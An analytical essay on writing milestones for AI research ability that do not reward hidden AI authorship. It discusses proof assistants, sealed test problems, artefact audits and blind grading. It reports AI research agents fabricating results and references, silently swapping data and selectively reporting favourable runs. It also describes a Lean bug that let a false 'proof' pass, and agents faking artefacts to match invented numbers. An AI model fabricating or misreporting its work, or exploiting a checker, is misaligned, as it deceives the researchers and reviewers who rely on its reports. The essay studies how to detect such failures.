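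OpenAI had already used the same forum for a test without deceiving its users. It took existing posts, had its models write replies offline, and asked human evaluators to score the persuasiveness of AI and human replies from 1 to 5. Evaluators may react less strongly than people whose own opinions are being challenged. An organiser could reduce this difference by recruiting volunteers who hold the opinions in question and measuring their views before and after reading.

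### Legal duties to disclose AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people know when they are interacting directly with one, so a covert chat test in the EU could conflict with the law. The European Commission states that the article applies from 2 August 2026, and EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement began that day.

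Anyone who uses AI to produce text on matters of public interest must also disclose this when publishing it. Guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued on 20 July describe an exception for text that has undergone human review or editorial control and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, matters of public interest include scientific developments open to public debate, and a cursory check doesn't count as review.

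This second duty probably doesn't apply until the paper appears, because sending a manuscript to referees isn't publishing it. By then, the journal's editing and a human author who takes responsibility for the paper may satisfy the exception. A developer who posts unreviewed AI text about public health on a forum, to see whether anyone notices, has a much weaker claim to the exception. Consented blinding avoids the question if judges score unpublished work and the organiser labels anything published later.

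## Criteria that test the work itself

Consented blinding removes the deception from a milestone, but the result still depends on what judges think of the work. The six kinds of criterion below depend much less on opinion, and none requires anyone to be unaware that an AI did the work. They range roughly from having a computer check every line of a proof to counting a result only once other people have found a use for it.

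### Computer-checked proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs without anyone having to find them convincing. The author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program's core, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier steps or from the axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics.

In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published the original proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected to need years to translate it into Lean, a proof assistant. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of code. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* adds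 that people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics or code beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Claude followed a published version of Wiles's argument, so the result shows that it could formalise difficult mathematics on a huge scale but doesn't show that it could have discovered the proof.

A system that can't prove a theorem has almost no chance of getting a false proof past the kernel, so the denominator of the likelihood ratio is close to zero. Repeated attempts therefore do little harm. If a checker passed one false proof in a million, a system that submitted ten thousand would have only a 1% chance of getting one through. At the NeurIPS committees' error rate, a system that submitted ten inadequate papers would have an 84.5% chance of getting at least one accepted.

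The easiest way to cheat is to prove a different theorem. If the assumptions in a formal statement contradict each other, Lean will accept a trivial proof of any conclusion. Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. This was simple for Fermat because Mathlib, Lean's main community library, already contained a statement of the theorem. A separate program confirmed that Claude's statement matched it.

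Less familiar problems take more work to check. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, 42% of them with complete Lean proofs. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) pointed out that people still had to compare the formal statements with the original problems. This comparison is a far smaller job than refereeing the proofs, but it needs experts.

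A cheat could also exploit a bug in Lean. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in a function that extracts part of a text. For a single character at an extremely distant position, the function's definition gave an empty text, but its compiled code returned the entire text. A cheat could use the two results to prove that an empty text equalled a non-empty one, and anything follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

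The bug was outside the kernel, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days. A user could also have caught the trick by having Lean list the proof's axioms, since the list included an extra assumption that the compiled code was correct. Claude's proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and two independent checking programs accepted it.

A milestone about discovery needs theorems that nobody has proved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, contains 68 problems that were open in August 2026, which Bloom selected from 652 for their interest and difficulty. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean for no more than $300. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and four other systems scored zero. The fixed list serves as an attempt register, which answers a complaint the paper quotes from the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." OpenAI's 372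 results came from about 4,000 problems, a rate of roughly 9%. That rate isn't comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 3%, because the problems and budgets differed, but both are more useful to a forecaster than a list of successes.

### Results that anyone can test

Some results need no proof because anyone can test them. If a system gives the factors of a large number, for example, a reader can multiply them to check the answer.

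HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a message. Its designers had built it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had found a faster way to recover HAWK's secret keys. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended, which would remove the efficiency that made it attractive.

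The model took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 to run. The researcher working with it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas.

Other people could check the attack without trusting Anthropic. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the company released code anyone can run to break a weakened practice version of HAWK in a few hours. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a cryptographer independently confirmed the result within about five hours of the announcement, and HAWK's designers withdrew HAWK after about 17 hours. The designers had known of the attack since June, so they had more than those 17 hours to decide. Everyone involved knew that an AI had found the attack, but that didn't affect whether the code worked.

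Anthropic's other result that day was much harder to check. The same model had improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. Nobody can run the attack, because it needs about 2⁸⁹ operations. The model found the method in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming that it was correct. A milestone defined as "a new attack on a cipher" would not distinguish this result from the first, which takes an afternoon to verify.

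A developer could rig a demonstration like the HAWK one by choosing the keys, since a program can "recover" any key already written into it. An outsider should generate a fresh key and give the program only the public half.

It is harder to prevent a developer from exaggerating the AI's share of the credit. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already shown that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics could halve its security, measured in bits. The model's contribution was finding such a symmetry. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. The university also reports that a person reached similar results later that week. Running the code shows that the attack works, but only someone who knows the earlier papers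 can judge how original it was.

### Unpublished problems with sealed answers

A system trained on most of the internet may produce a correct answer by retrieving it rather than working it out. To rule this out, a tester can set problems whose solutions nobody has published and keep the answers secret until the test is over.

In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten questions from their own mathematical research. They had already solved each one, with a proof of about five pages or less, and they put the encrypted answers online. They released the solutions about a week later. Encryption kept the answers from AI systems, which were allowed to search the web, and let the mathematicians show later that they had the answers from the start.

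Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that in the organisers' own tests, AI systems produced confident proofs of all ten problems, but only two were correct. The precautions did not keep every answer secret. A nearly identical proof of one of the two solved problems turned out to exist already, and a sketch of another solution was in an archived copy of an organiser's website, though the systems failed to complete it.

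Human help was another problem. OpenAI spent a week on the questions with "expert feedback" from mathematicians. The rules did not allow this help, and an outsider couldn't tell how much of the work the experts had done. OpenAI believed that six of its ten solutions were probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six.

For the next round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues therefore ran every test themselves (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). They gave each system 24 hours and no human input, and published the logs. They screened candidate problems on models whose providers had agreed to keep no data, and discarded one because the model's answer immediately reduced it to a known result. In June at least one of the four systems solved seven of the ten problems. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) reported that by October the best system,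 ProofCouncil, had solved nine of ten new problems, and GPT-6 Astra on its own had solved seven. ProofCouncil is an academic team's program that combines models from several companies. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none.

This is rapid progress, although ten problems are too few to measure it precisely. A system that solves nine of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. The June scores may also understate how well the systems would do on typical research questions, because the screening models had failed on every problem in the set.

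Even when a problem's answer is sealed, the ideas needed to reach it may already be published. Richard Schwartz wrote one June problem as a variation on his own published theorem about paper Möbius bands, and worded it so that a system couldn't simply quote the earlier result. Three systems solved it by adapting his published proof to the new setting, and several of their solutions borrowed his phrasing, and even his labels, without citing him. Recognising that an old proof can be adapted is a mathematical skill, but a milestone about original ideas shouldn't count it.

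### Re-running code and checking data

Most research can't be reduced to a proof or a demonstration, but a checker can still compare a paper with its artefacts by running the code, matching the reported numbers to the output and looking up the references. Bohannon's paper on a lichen drug and the grievance hoaxers' paper on dog parks would have failed at once, because no experiment had been done for either.

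Treude, Poskitt and Hoda (2026), in *Rethinking Artifact Evaluation for Software Engineering in the Age of Generative AI*, argue that reviewers should now spend more of their time checking the work itself. Good writing used to take effort, so it was some evidence of careful work. AI has made good writing easy to produce, but checking an analysis is as laborious as ever.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) measured how much access to artefacts changes the assessment of a paper. ResearchArena, the set-up used in the study, gave 13 computer science topics to three AI agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Moonshot's Kimi Code. Each agent carried out a research project on every topic three times. This produced 117 papers, which cost about $9 each. An AI reviewer from Stanford first scored only the manuscripts, from 0 to 10. The three agents then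 reviewed every paper with read-only access to its code and logs. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper and its artefacts.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with artefacts | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper does not match its artefacts | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fabricated references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
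| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments depart from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Claude Code's papers scored about as well as the average human submission to ICLR 2025, which the same reviewer scored at 5.42, when the reviewer saw only the manuscripts. Its lead over Codex almost disappeared when the reviewer also had the artefacts.

The researchers identified three types of failure. Some papers contained fabricated results, such as numbers that didn't match the output files or comparisons with methods the agent had never run. Others were underpowered, drawing conclusions from too little evidence, such as one small dataset. In the third type, the agent left out part of an experiment it had planned. Codex rarely fabricated anything, but it often scaled its projects down to pilot studies. A reader of the manuscripts could have spotted many of the pilot studies but few of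 the fabrications.

The drop in scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two sets of scores came from different reviewers and the second group may have been harsher. No one reviewed the human ICLR papers with their artefacts either, so we don't know how far their scores would have fallen. The inspection by hand is more convincing, because whether a number matches the output file doesn't depend on how harsh the reviewer is. The researchers concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top venue, but the agents they tested date from the spring of 2026, and newer models may well do better.

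Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, for four subtler faults: choosing flattering benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing measures of success, and selecting results after seeing them. They invented a task, learning a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes, so that neither system could have been trained on it.

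Neither system used the test data during training, and the researchers found no sign that either chose metrics to make its results look better. But both sometimes substituted data they had generated themselves, or used only part of the data provided, without mentioning it in the paper. When deciding what to report, both also favoured experiments that had scored well on the test set.

For example, suppose a system tries 20 versions of a method, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on 1,000 examples. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 72.7% on average. A paper that reports only that version appears to describe an improvement of nearly three points without stating anything false, but the log also contains the other 19 scores.

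Luo and colleagues then asked an AI auditor to tell flawed projects from sound ones. It was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it saw only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives later figures from the same project of 53.7% and 81.5%. At those later rates, if the auditor erred equally often in both directions, a sound project would be about 1.2 times as likely as a flawed one to pass an audit of the paper alone, and about 4.4 times as likely to pass one that included the logs and code. A concealment requirement rules out the better audit because it keeps the logs secret.

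An agent can also fake artefacts. If it invents a number for its paper, it can write the same number into the results file. Rerunning the code exposes this, unless the checker copies the expected answer. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes an AI checker that receives the code and a description of the method but never sees the reported results. It runs small versions of the most important experiments, which takes less compute than full runs but can confirm only the direction of an effect.

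Re-running an experiment also can't reveal that it was badly designed. The AI Scientist's workshop paper, whose test data overlapped with its training data, would probably have reproduced perfectly. Somebody, preferably independent, has to read the code as well as run it. *FARS* (2026) describes a research system whose developers recruited human experts and paired their reviews with an audit of each paper's artefacts. That is good practice, but a developer that audits its own system decides what to look for, so outsiders need the same files.

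### Blind grading by experts

Expert graders can assess qualities that no program can check, such as whether an argument is clear or a method is new. They can agree beforehand to grade work without being told whether a person or an AI produced it.

First Proof used this method to grade its proofs. For the June round, the organisers recruited 30 mathematicians, three for each problem, and replaced the names of the AI systems with those of animals such as Ocelot and Badger. Two or three referees read each solution and gave it one of four grades, from essentially flawless to reject. To separate minor errors from major ones, the organisers asked referees whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without seeing the correction themselves. This is more useful than asking them to "rate the quality from 1 to 10", because two referees are likely to understand it the same way.

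The referees found strengths and weaknesses that a count of correct answers would have missed. One solution, to a problem about random processes, took a different approach from the human proof and impressed them. But the AI solutions often laid out routine steps in detail and rushed through the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. In October the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, where a journal would have combined them in a single verdict. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations.

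The October round also deducted marks for wrong answers, which discourages bluffing. If a wrong answer loses as many marks as a right one gains, answering raises a system's score on average only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

The referees knew that every solution came from an AI, so the grades don't show how the systems compare with people. The organisers could make that comparison by adding the human proofs they already have to the pool. The same method would suit finished professional work. Engineers could grade two designs for the same bridge, one by an AI and one by a practising engineer, without knowing which was which.

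A developer could game this kind of test by submitting the best of many attempts, or by training its system to write in a style that graders like. First Proof prevents developers from picking the best attempt by running each system once. Training for style is harder to stop, though graders who must point to a specific error have less room to reward it. Expert time is the main limit. First Proof needed thirty specialists for ten problems, and few organisations could repeat that every month.

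### Use by other people

When other people rely on a result, it has passed a test that nobody had to organise. A milestone could require an independent group to repeat an experiment, adopt a method or build on a theorem within two years. The developer would disclose AI's role first, so that everyone who used the result knew about it.

HAWK is a strong example because its designers had spent years on the scheme and still withdrew it because of the attack. People who act on a result against their own interests have probably checked it.

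OpenAI's mathematical proofs show what the public can learn after a release. Within four days, the company had withdrawn three and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues describe as normal for mathematics at this level. A forecaster who waited a year would know much more about how many had held up and whether mathematicians were using them.

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could be tested in a similar way. It contains 29,511 theorems, and in a few years someone could count how many of them other projects have used. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who started the community effort to formalise the theorem, said such machine-written proofs are now "robust enough to be built upon", but Anthropic says most of the code isn't yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

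Citations are the easiest kind of use to count and the easiest to fake, as the Ike Antkare hoax showed. Some authors will also cite an AI-written paper only as a curiosity. Counting only the uses that would fail if the result were wrong avoids both problems. For example, a theorem whose proof relies on the paper's lemma would count, but a passing mention in an introduction would not.

The main drawback is delay, because the system behind a result may be several generations old by the time anyone replicates it. A result going unused is also weak evidence against the system, since researchers ignore most human papers too, and some may avoid a result because an AI produced it. This criterion is better for confirming a milestone than for giving early warning.

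### Philosophy, history and fiction

Much work in the humanities can't be checked by running code or opening a sealed envelope. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, separates three questions that reviewers ask about scientific work: whether it is valid, novel and significant. A checker can assess validity by working through how the evidence supports the claims, but novelty and significance depend partly on what a field already knows and cares about. The same division helps with other kinds of writing, though less can be checked in philosophy than in history, and less still in fiction.

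An archivist can check much of a history article, including whether a letter exists, whether a quotation is accurate and whether a date is right. An archive could also run a sealed test by holding back a newly found diary, asking the system to predict what it reveals about a disputed event, and then opening it. But two historians can agree on every document and still disagree about why a war began, and neither the archivist's checks nor the sealed test would settle which of them had written the better account.

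A proof assistant can show that a philosophical conclusion follows from its premises, but philosophers rarely disagree about that. A checker can also confirm that the author has described opponents' views fairly. Ma's proposal for science, a map that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions, might help in philosophy because a critic could challenge one link without reconstructing the whole argument, but the map wouldn't show whether the argument was deep or just well organized.

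Questioning the author would help more. Shah's interviews at TMLR exposed people who could not explain their own papers, and a philosopher could similarly question an AI system by raising new objections. A system that answered them well would show more understanding than a single finished essay can. The philosopher can only do this if they know which system to question.

Almost nothing in fiction can be checked except copying and consistency. Beyond that, an organiser can ask readers to agree to judge the work without knowing who wrote it, then see whether people still want to read it once they know. The organiser should also require drafts and logs, since otherwise a skilled human editor could supply whatever made the story good.

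The main disadvantage of using judges is a higher rate of false passes. A kernel almost never accepts a bad proof, but judges often accept a weak essay, so the number of attempts matters again. Adding judges can close some of this gap. Suppose five independent panels each had the error rates of the NeurIPS committees, accepting 48% of good work and 17% of bad. At least three of the five would accept good work 46% of the time and bad work 3.7% of the time. The likelihood ratio would rise from 2.8 to about 12.

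That is useful evidence, although much weaker than a checked proof. It also depends on the panels making different mistakes. Five panels of literary editors with the same tastes might all be fooled by the same story, as the editors of The Martello Journal believe they were. Choosing judges from different schools and countries would help, but some disagreements about art are not mistakes, and adding more panels will not resolve them.

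### Are these tests too narrow?

A critic could object that each of the tests above examines only a fragment of intellectual work, so a system might pass them all and still produce nothing interesting. A good journal asks its referees whether a paper is correct, original and worth reading, and it lets the author choose the problem.

First Proof's organisers concede much of this. They tested only the last stage of research, after somebody has posed the question and developed the concepts needed to answer it. They point out that Grigori Perelman could prove the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional shapes, only because William Thurston had found a new way to think about such shapes and Richard Hamilton had invented a way to study how they change. A test that set only the final problem would have given Thurston and Hamilton no credit. In June the organisers still had no concrete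 proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

The AES result shows the same gap. Claude had the idea that made the attack work, but a researcher decided the problem was worth attempting. Claude at first insisted that nobody could improve on existing attacks. The researcher told it to try anyway, suggested the seven-round version and steered it back when it wanted to switch to an easier cipher.

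However, getting AI work accepted undetected doesn't fill this gap. A journal weighs originality and importance, but a bare "accept" doesn't show how much either counted. Referees also miss errors that a narrower test would catch, such as the overlapping data in The AI Scientist's paper.

Testers can also establish that a problem matters before the AI starts work on it. Mathematicians cared about Erdős's problems long before any machine attempted them, so a system that solves one has done something they already valued. HAWK was already worth attacking because of its place in the US standards process. In such cases people choose the goal openly, and a computer or a short demonstration confirms that the system has reached it.

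This still leaves the choice of questions, which probably only expert opinion can judge at present. A panel could be told that it will receive research questions from both AI systems and people, rank them without knowing which are which, and check five years later which ones anybody had pursued.

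## Writing a milestone and judging a claim

Anyone drafting a milestone should settle eight things before a developer tries to meet it. The table lists each one and what tends to happen if the drafter leaves it out.

| Field | What to write | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The kind of work, its subject and length, and the ability it should show | Success in one easy case counts for a whole field |
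| Quality bar | A proof, a score or a comparison with specified human work | Any gatekeeper will do, including one that accepts nonsense |
| System and human help | The exact model version, its budget, and what people may do at each stage | Staff do the hard part, or nobody knows which system succeeded |
| Judges | Who they are, who picks them and what they have agreed to | Reviewers work unpaid on a test they never joined |
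| Attempt register | Every submission that will count, listed before the first | One lucky success hides the failures |
| Disclosure | When organisers, judges and the public each learn of AI's role | The developer chooses the moment, or stays silent |
| Checking | Who receives the code, data, logs or proofs, and what they do with them | Invented results pass |
| Decision | Who declares the milestone met, on what evidence and by what date | The argument never ends |

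### Filling in the fields

A milestone's task and quality bar have to support the conclusion people will draw from a success. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that a test score doesn't measure ability directly, so inferring ability from it relies on some theory of what it means to be capable at the task. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from automated driving. A company can count its cars' crashes accurately, but a lower count doesn't show that the cars are safer until someone has established how the count relates to safety. Cars that drove only on empty roads would also have few crashes. The same problem applies to counting journal acceptances. It helps to complete the sentence "If this happens, we will conclude that…" and then list what else could make it happen.

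*Best practices for question writing*, a guide for forecasters, describes two faults that such a list should catch. One is a spurious resolution, in which an event fits the question's wording but not its intent. For example, a question about deaths in the South China Sea, meant to be about conflict, could resolve because a battleship accidentally ran over a fishing boat. SCIgen's acceptance would have been a spurious resolution of a milestone about machine-written research. The other fault is a trivial pathway, in which something unrelated to the intended subject decides the outcome. A milestone meant to measure good writing has this fault if an AI can pass by disguising its work as human.

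A single ambiguous word can also make a milestone hard to judge. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* uses the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" "Expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these may come months apart. Similarly, a conference paper is accepted, presented and published on different dates, and the developer can withdraw it in between.

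*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) is the best example to follow for the system and the attempt register. It covers behavioural experiments in which AI agents replace human participants. An extra run takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher can try many prompts and models and report only what worked. To show the danger, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, in which a number seen earlier pulls later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to its reverse, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion.

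On her registration form, researchers give the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, and limits on length and retries. A developer could still experiment in private and register only the set-up that succeeded, so researchers must also state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. They can lie about this, but putting a false statement on record is riskier than saying nothing. Researchers may change their plans along the way if they write the rule for doing so in advance. For a milestone, the rule might be, "If reviewers reject the first five papers, we will switch to version 2 and submit five more." All ten papers would then count.

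Horton and colleagues see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that high costs used to limit how many variations researchers tried, and registration has to replace that limit. Her argument is even stronger for milestones, because no one can rerun a journal's decision the way they could a cheap experiment.

The disclosure field should specify standard wording as well as a date, because the EA Forum found that authors who described their AI use in their own words disclosed both too much and too little.

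For deciding whether a milestone has been met, Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend defined terms, explicit dates, rules for borderline cases and a fall-back in case a source disappears. They also recommend the forecaster Philip Tetlock's "Clairvoyance Test", which a milestone passes if someone who could see the future could say for certain whether the event had happened. The test is useful, but a milestone can pass it and still be impossible to settle. For example, if "AI-written" had an exact definition, a clairvoyant could say when LessWrong first featured an undisclosed AI-written post, but Metaculus' staff could not.

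Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* warns against questions that depend on somebody saying particular words, because people under pressure speak vaguely or say nothing. A milestone that depends on a confession has the same fault.

Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, and checking a paper's code takes far longer. But it accepts decisions published by an outside body, so a panel can check the code and publish a one-line verdict that the staff only have to read.

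The drafter must also decide how much to leave to that panel. *Systematizing Epistemics* contrasts writing every detail in advance with stating principles and a procedure for applying them later. Doing some of each makes sense for a milestone that may stay open for ten years. The drafter should fix the pass mark, the register and the dates from the start, because a panel that knew the result could adjust them to get the outcome it wanted. The panel can decide later whether a particular correction counts as "minor copy-editing", provided it publishes its reasons.

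### The equal-score test

Enclosing a truthful note about authorship with the submission shows whether disclosed work could meet a milestone at all. Drafters should also apply a stricter test by comparing two hypothetical systems that produce equally good work, one that hides its authorship and one that discloses it. If the system that discloses would score lower, the draft contains a concealment requirement.

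Some milestone clauses reward deception by their wording, such as "passes AI-text detectors". Others do so only in practice. A milestone that requires winning a literary prize may allow labelled AI stories, but if judges marked those stories down, the developer would still have a reason to hide the AI's role. Judges can remove that reason by agreeing to read entries without knowing which are AI-written. A milestone that requires a computer-checked proof needs no change, because the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof.

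The test applies an older idea about measurement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of "construct-irrelevant variance", or score differences that come from something other than the ability under study. Its example is AI that raises a score through superficial fluency or length. Credit for going unnoticed is irrelevant in the same way, unless the tester wants to measure impersonation.

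Metaculus has a rule with a similar purpose. Question writers should imagine stakes so high that somebody interferes to change the outcome, and avoid the question if that interference would be illegal or harmful. The LessWrong question now rewards breaking the site's labelling policy. The harm would be small, and Metaculus allows exceptions for matters of clear public interest, but a different wording could have served that interest just as well.

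A draft milestone can pass the equal-score test and still be useless. If it requires publication in a journal that will print anything for a fee, systems that disclose that they are AI will do as well as systems that hide it.

### Rewriting the LessWrong milestone

| Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|
| The date when LessWrong first curates a post that is AI-written but "not revealed to have been AI-written at the time of curation" | Before January 1, 2029, will an AI system write posts about as good as those of authors whom LessWrong has curated? An organiser independent of the developer registers one model version and its prompts. The system writes 32 posts, and nobody edits or discards any. The organiser collects 32 unpublished posts by people who have each had a post curated, with version histories showing that they wrote without AI. Sixteen LessWrong readers agree to judge a mixed,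 unlabelled pool. Each scores eight AI posts and eight human ones from 1 to 10, so that every post gets four scores. The organiser then reveals the authors and publishes all posts, scores and logs. The answer is yes if the 95% confidence interval for the AI average minus the human average lies wholly above −1. Only the first three registered tests count. Metaculus decides from the published scores, and cancels the question if nobody has run a test. |

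LessWrong's *FAQ* explains that moderators curate about three posts a week that seem "especially well-written, insightful, instructive, or otherwise important". Judges can use those qualities as their marking guide. The headline reads "about as good" because this test allows a shortfall of up to one point, and the Metaculus checklist warns against headlines that claim more than the criteria do.

If scores vary as much as in the earlier sample-size example, a system that equals the human authors has about an 80% chance of passing each test. A system that is a full point worse has a 2.5% chance of passing each test, and about a 7% chance of passing at least one of three. This is why the wording limits the number of tests.

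The new wording replaces a real editorial decision with the judgment of volunteers in an experiment. Curated posts go out by email to more than 30,000 subscribers, and moderators may choose more carefully with that audience in mind than volunteers would. The standard is also slightly different, since an author who has been curated once doesn't always write at that level. The new version also takes much more work. At fifteen minutes a post, the judges would spend 64 hours reading, while Metaculus could leave the old question open for years with almost no effort.

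A simpler version of the milestone would be the first time LessWrong curates a post that carried an AI label from the start. Nobody would have to break a rule to meet it. But a long wait would be hard to interpret, because the moderators might be reacting to the label rather than to the quality of the posts.

### Rewriting the Nobel milestone

| Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|
| Build AI that does research autonomously and wins a Nobel Prize by 2050; "practically achieved" once "the Nobel Prize committee is alerted for any confusion on potential recipients" | Before January 1, 2046, will an AI system publish a discovery in physics, chemistry or medicine that experts later rank with Nobel-winning work? The developer registers each research programme before it begins and reports how every one ended. People may choose the field, supply materials and carry out laboratory steps. The system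 chooses the question, forms the hypothesis and interprets the results, and published logs show that it did. The first paper states the system's role. Two groups with no ties to the developer reproduce the central result. In 2050 the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, appoints nine specialists, or a national academy does so if it declines. Each specialist ranks the discovery against five prize-winning ones from the same field, drawn at random. The answer is yes if at least six specialists place it above two or more of the five. The academy publishes the verdict by December 31, 2050. |

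Kitano wants a system that makes strategic choices about what to study and can explain the value of its discoveries, so the new wording lets people choose only the field. A developer whose system tests hypotheses exhaustively might register thousands of programmes that lead nowhere, and these failures shouldn't count against it. Two independent groups will rarely reproduce a false result, so making many attempts does much less harm here than it does under journal peer review.

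The rewritten milestone loses the prize, which is famous and needs no explanation. Judging is also slow, so a discovery published in 2047 would come too late to count. Some specialists may rank the discovery lower because they will know an AI made it, and no organiser can hide the origin of a result that a whole field has been discussing for years. The milestone also requires only one discovery, whereas Kitano wants a continuous flow, though the register would show how often the system succeeded.

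### Rewriting the essay milestone

| Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|
| A history essay, written for a high-school class, that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors", for example on how whaling affected the industrial revolution | On June 1, 2027, will an AI system write history essays that earn top grades? Three history teachers set 40 new questions that day. One registered model version writes a single essay of about 1,000 words on each, and nobody edits or replaces any. Forty students answer the same questions under supervision, without AI. Eight teachers from other schools agree to mark a mixed, unlabelled pool against a published mark scheme, two to an essay. A historian checks every quotation and reference. An essay fails if it invents a source or copies a passage without credit. The answer is yes if both markers give at least 32 of the 40 AI essays the top grade.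 The examining body that runs the test publishes the essays, marks and authors by September 1, 2027. |

The new wording replaces the plagiarism detector with checks for copying and invented sources, the two things in the text itself that a teacher has reason to object to. Including students' essays makes it possible to blind the markers, and the grades those essays receive show whether the markers were unusually strict or generous.

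A school might also want to know whether a pupil could hand in an AI essay without getting caught. This version doesn't measure that, which requires a separate test of the school's detector and its teachers.

The rewrite is also an example of what *Best practices for question writing* calls "failed parameter tuning", which means choosing numbers that leave little uncertainty. The milestone Grace and colleagues asked researchers about in 2016 was hard at the time, but by 2022 AI had earned average marks on university physics essays. A current system would very probably pass on its first attempt. The test would still be useful as a record, but a forecaster should ask for something harder, such as essays based on a box of letters that no historian has described.

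### Judging a company's claim

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, announces that its system Orrin "does research at the level of a leading machine-learning conference". As evidence, it says that such a conference accepted one of Orrin's papers and that the reviewers never suspected an AI. An outsider should ask these questions, in this order:

1. What result would have counted against the claim, and did the company say so beforehand? Ask for a dated statement.
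2. How many papers did Orrin submit, and what happened to each? Ask for every decision and score, including withdrawals and earlier versions of Orrin, and for the acceptance rate of each track.
3. How did the company choose what to submit? Ask for the number of ideas, runs and finished drafts, and who picked among them.
4. What did people do? Ask for the hours they spent at each stage, including on replies to reviewers.
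5. Who at the conference knew, and what had the reviewers agreed to? Ask for the date on which the company told the organisers.
6. Does the work hold up? Ask for the code, data and logs, the share of reported numbers that a rerun reproduces, and the number of references that don't exist.
7. Who did the checking, and who paid them?

The opening question comes from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for companies' reports on dangerous abilities in their models. The standard requires a report to state what evidence would have significantly changed its conclusion. A report earns full credit only if it also says whether the company registered this beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. Without advance registration, a company can decide what counts as success after seeing the results.

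Larkfield replies that it made no such statement. It submitted one paper to a track that accepts 25% of submissions. Orrin had written 60 drafts, and two researchers picked the best one, then spent 30 hours on figures and replies to reviewers. Nobody told the conference that Orrin had written the paper. The company has released everything, and a university group that it didn't pay reran the main experiment. The group found an improvement of 1.8 points, compared with the 2.0 reported in the paper. All the references exist.

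Given the NeurIPS committees' error rates, one acceptance from one submission would raise a reader's belief in the claim from 20% to 41%. But that calculation is valid only if the paper is typical of Orrin's work, and the researchers chose it from 60 drafts. If only one of those drafts was any good, and the researchers could recognise it, they would have submitted the same paper.

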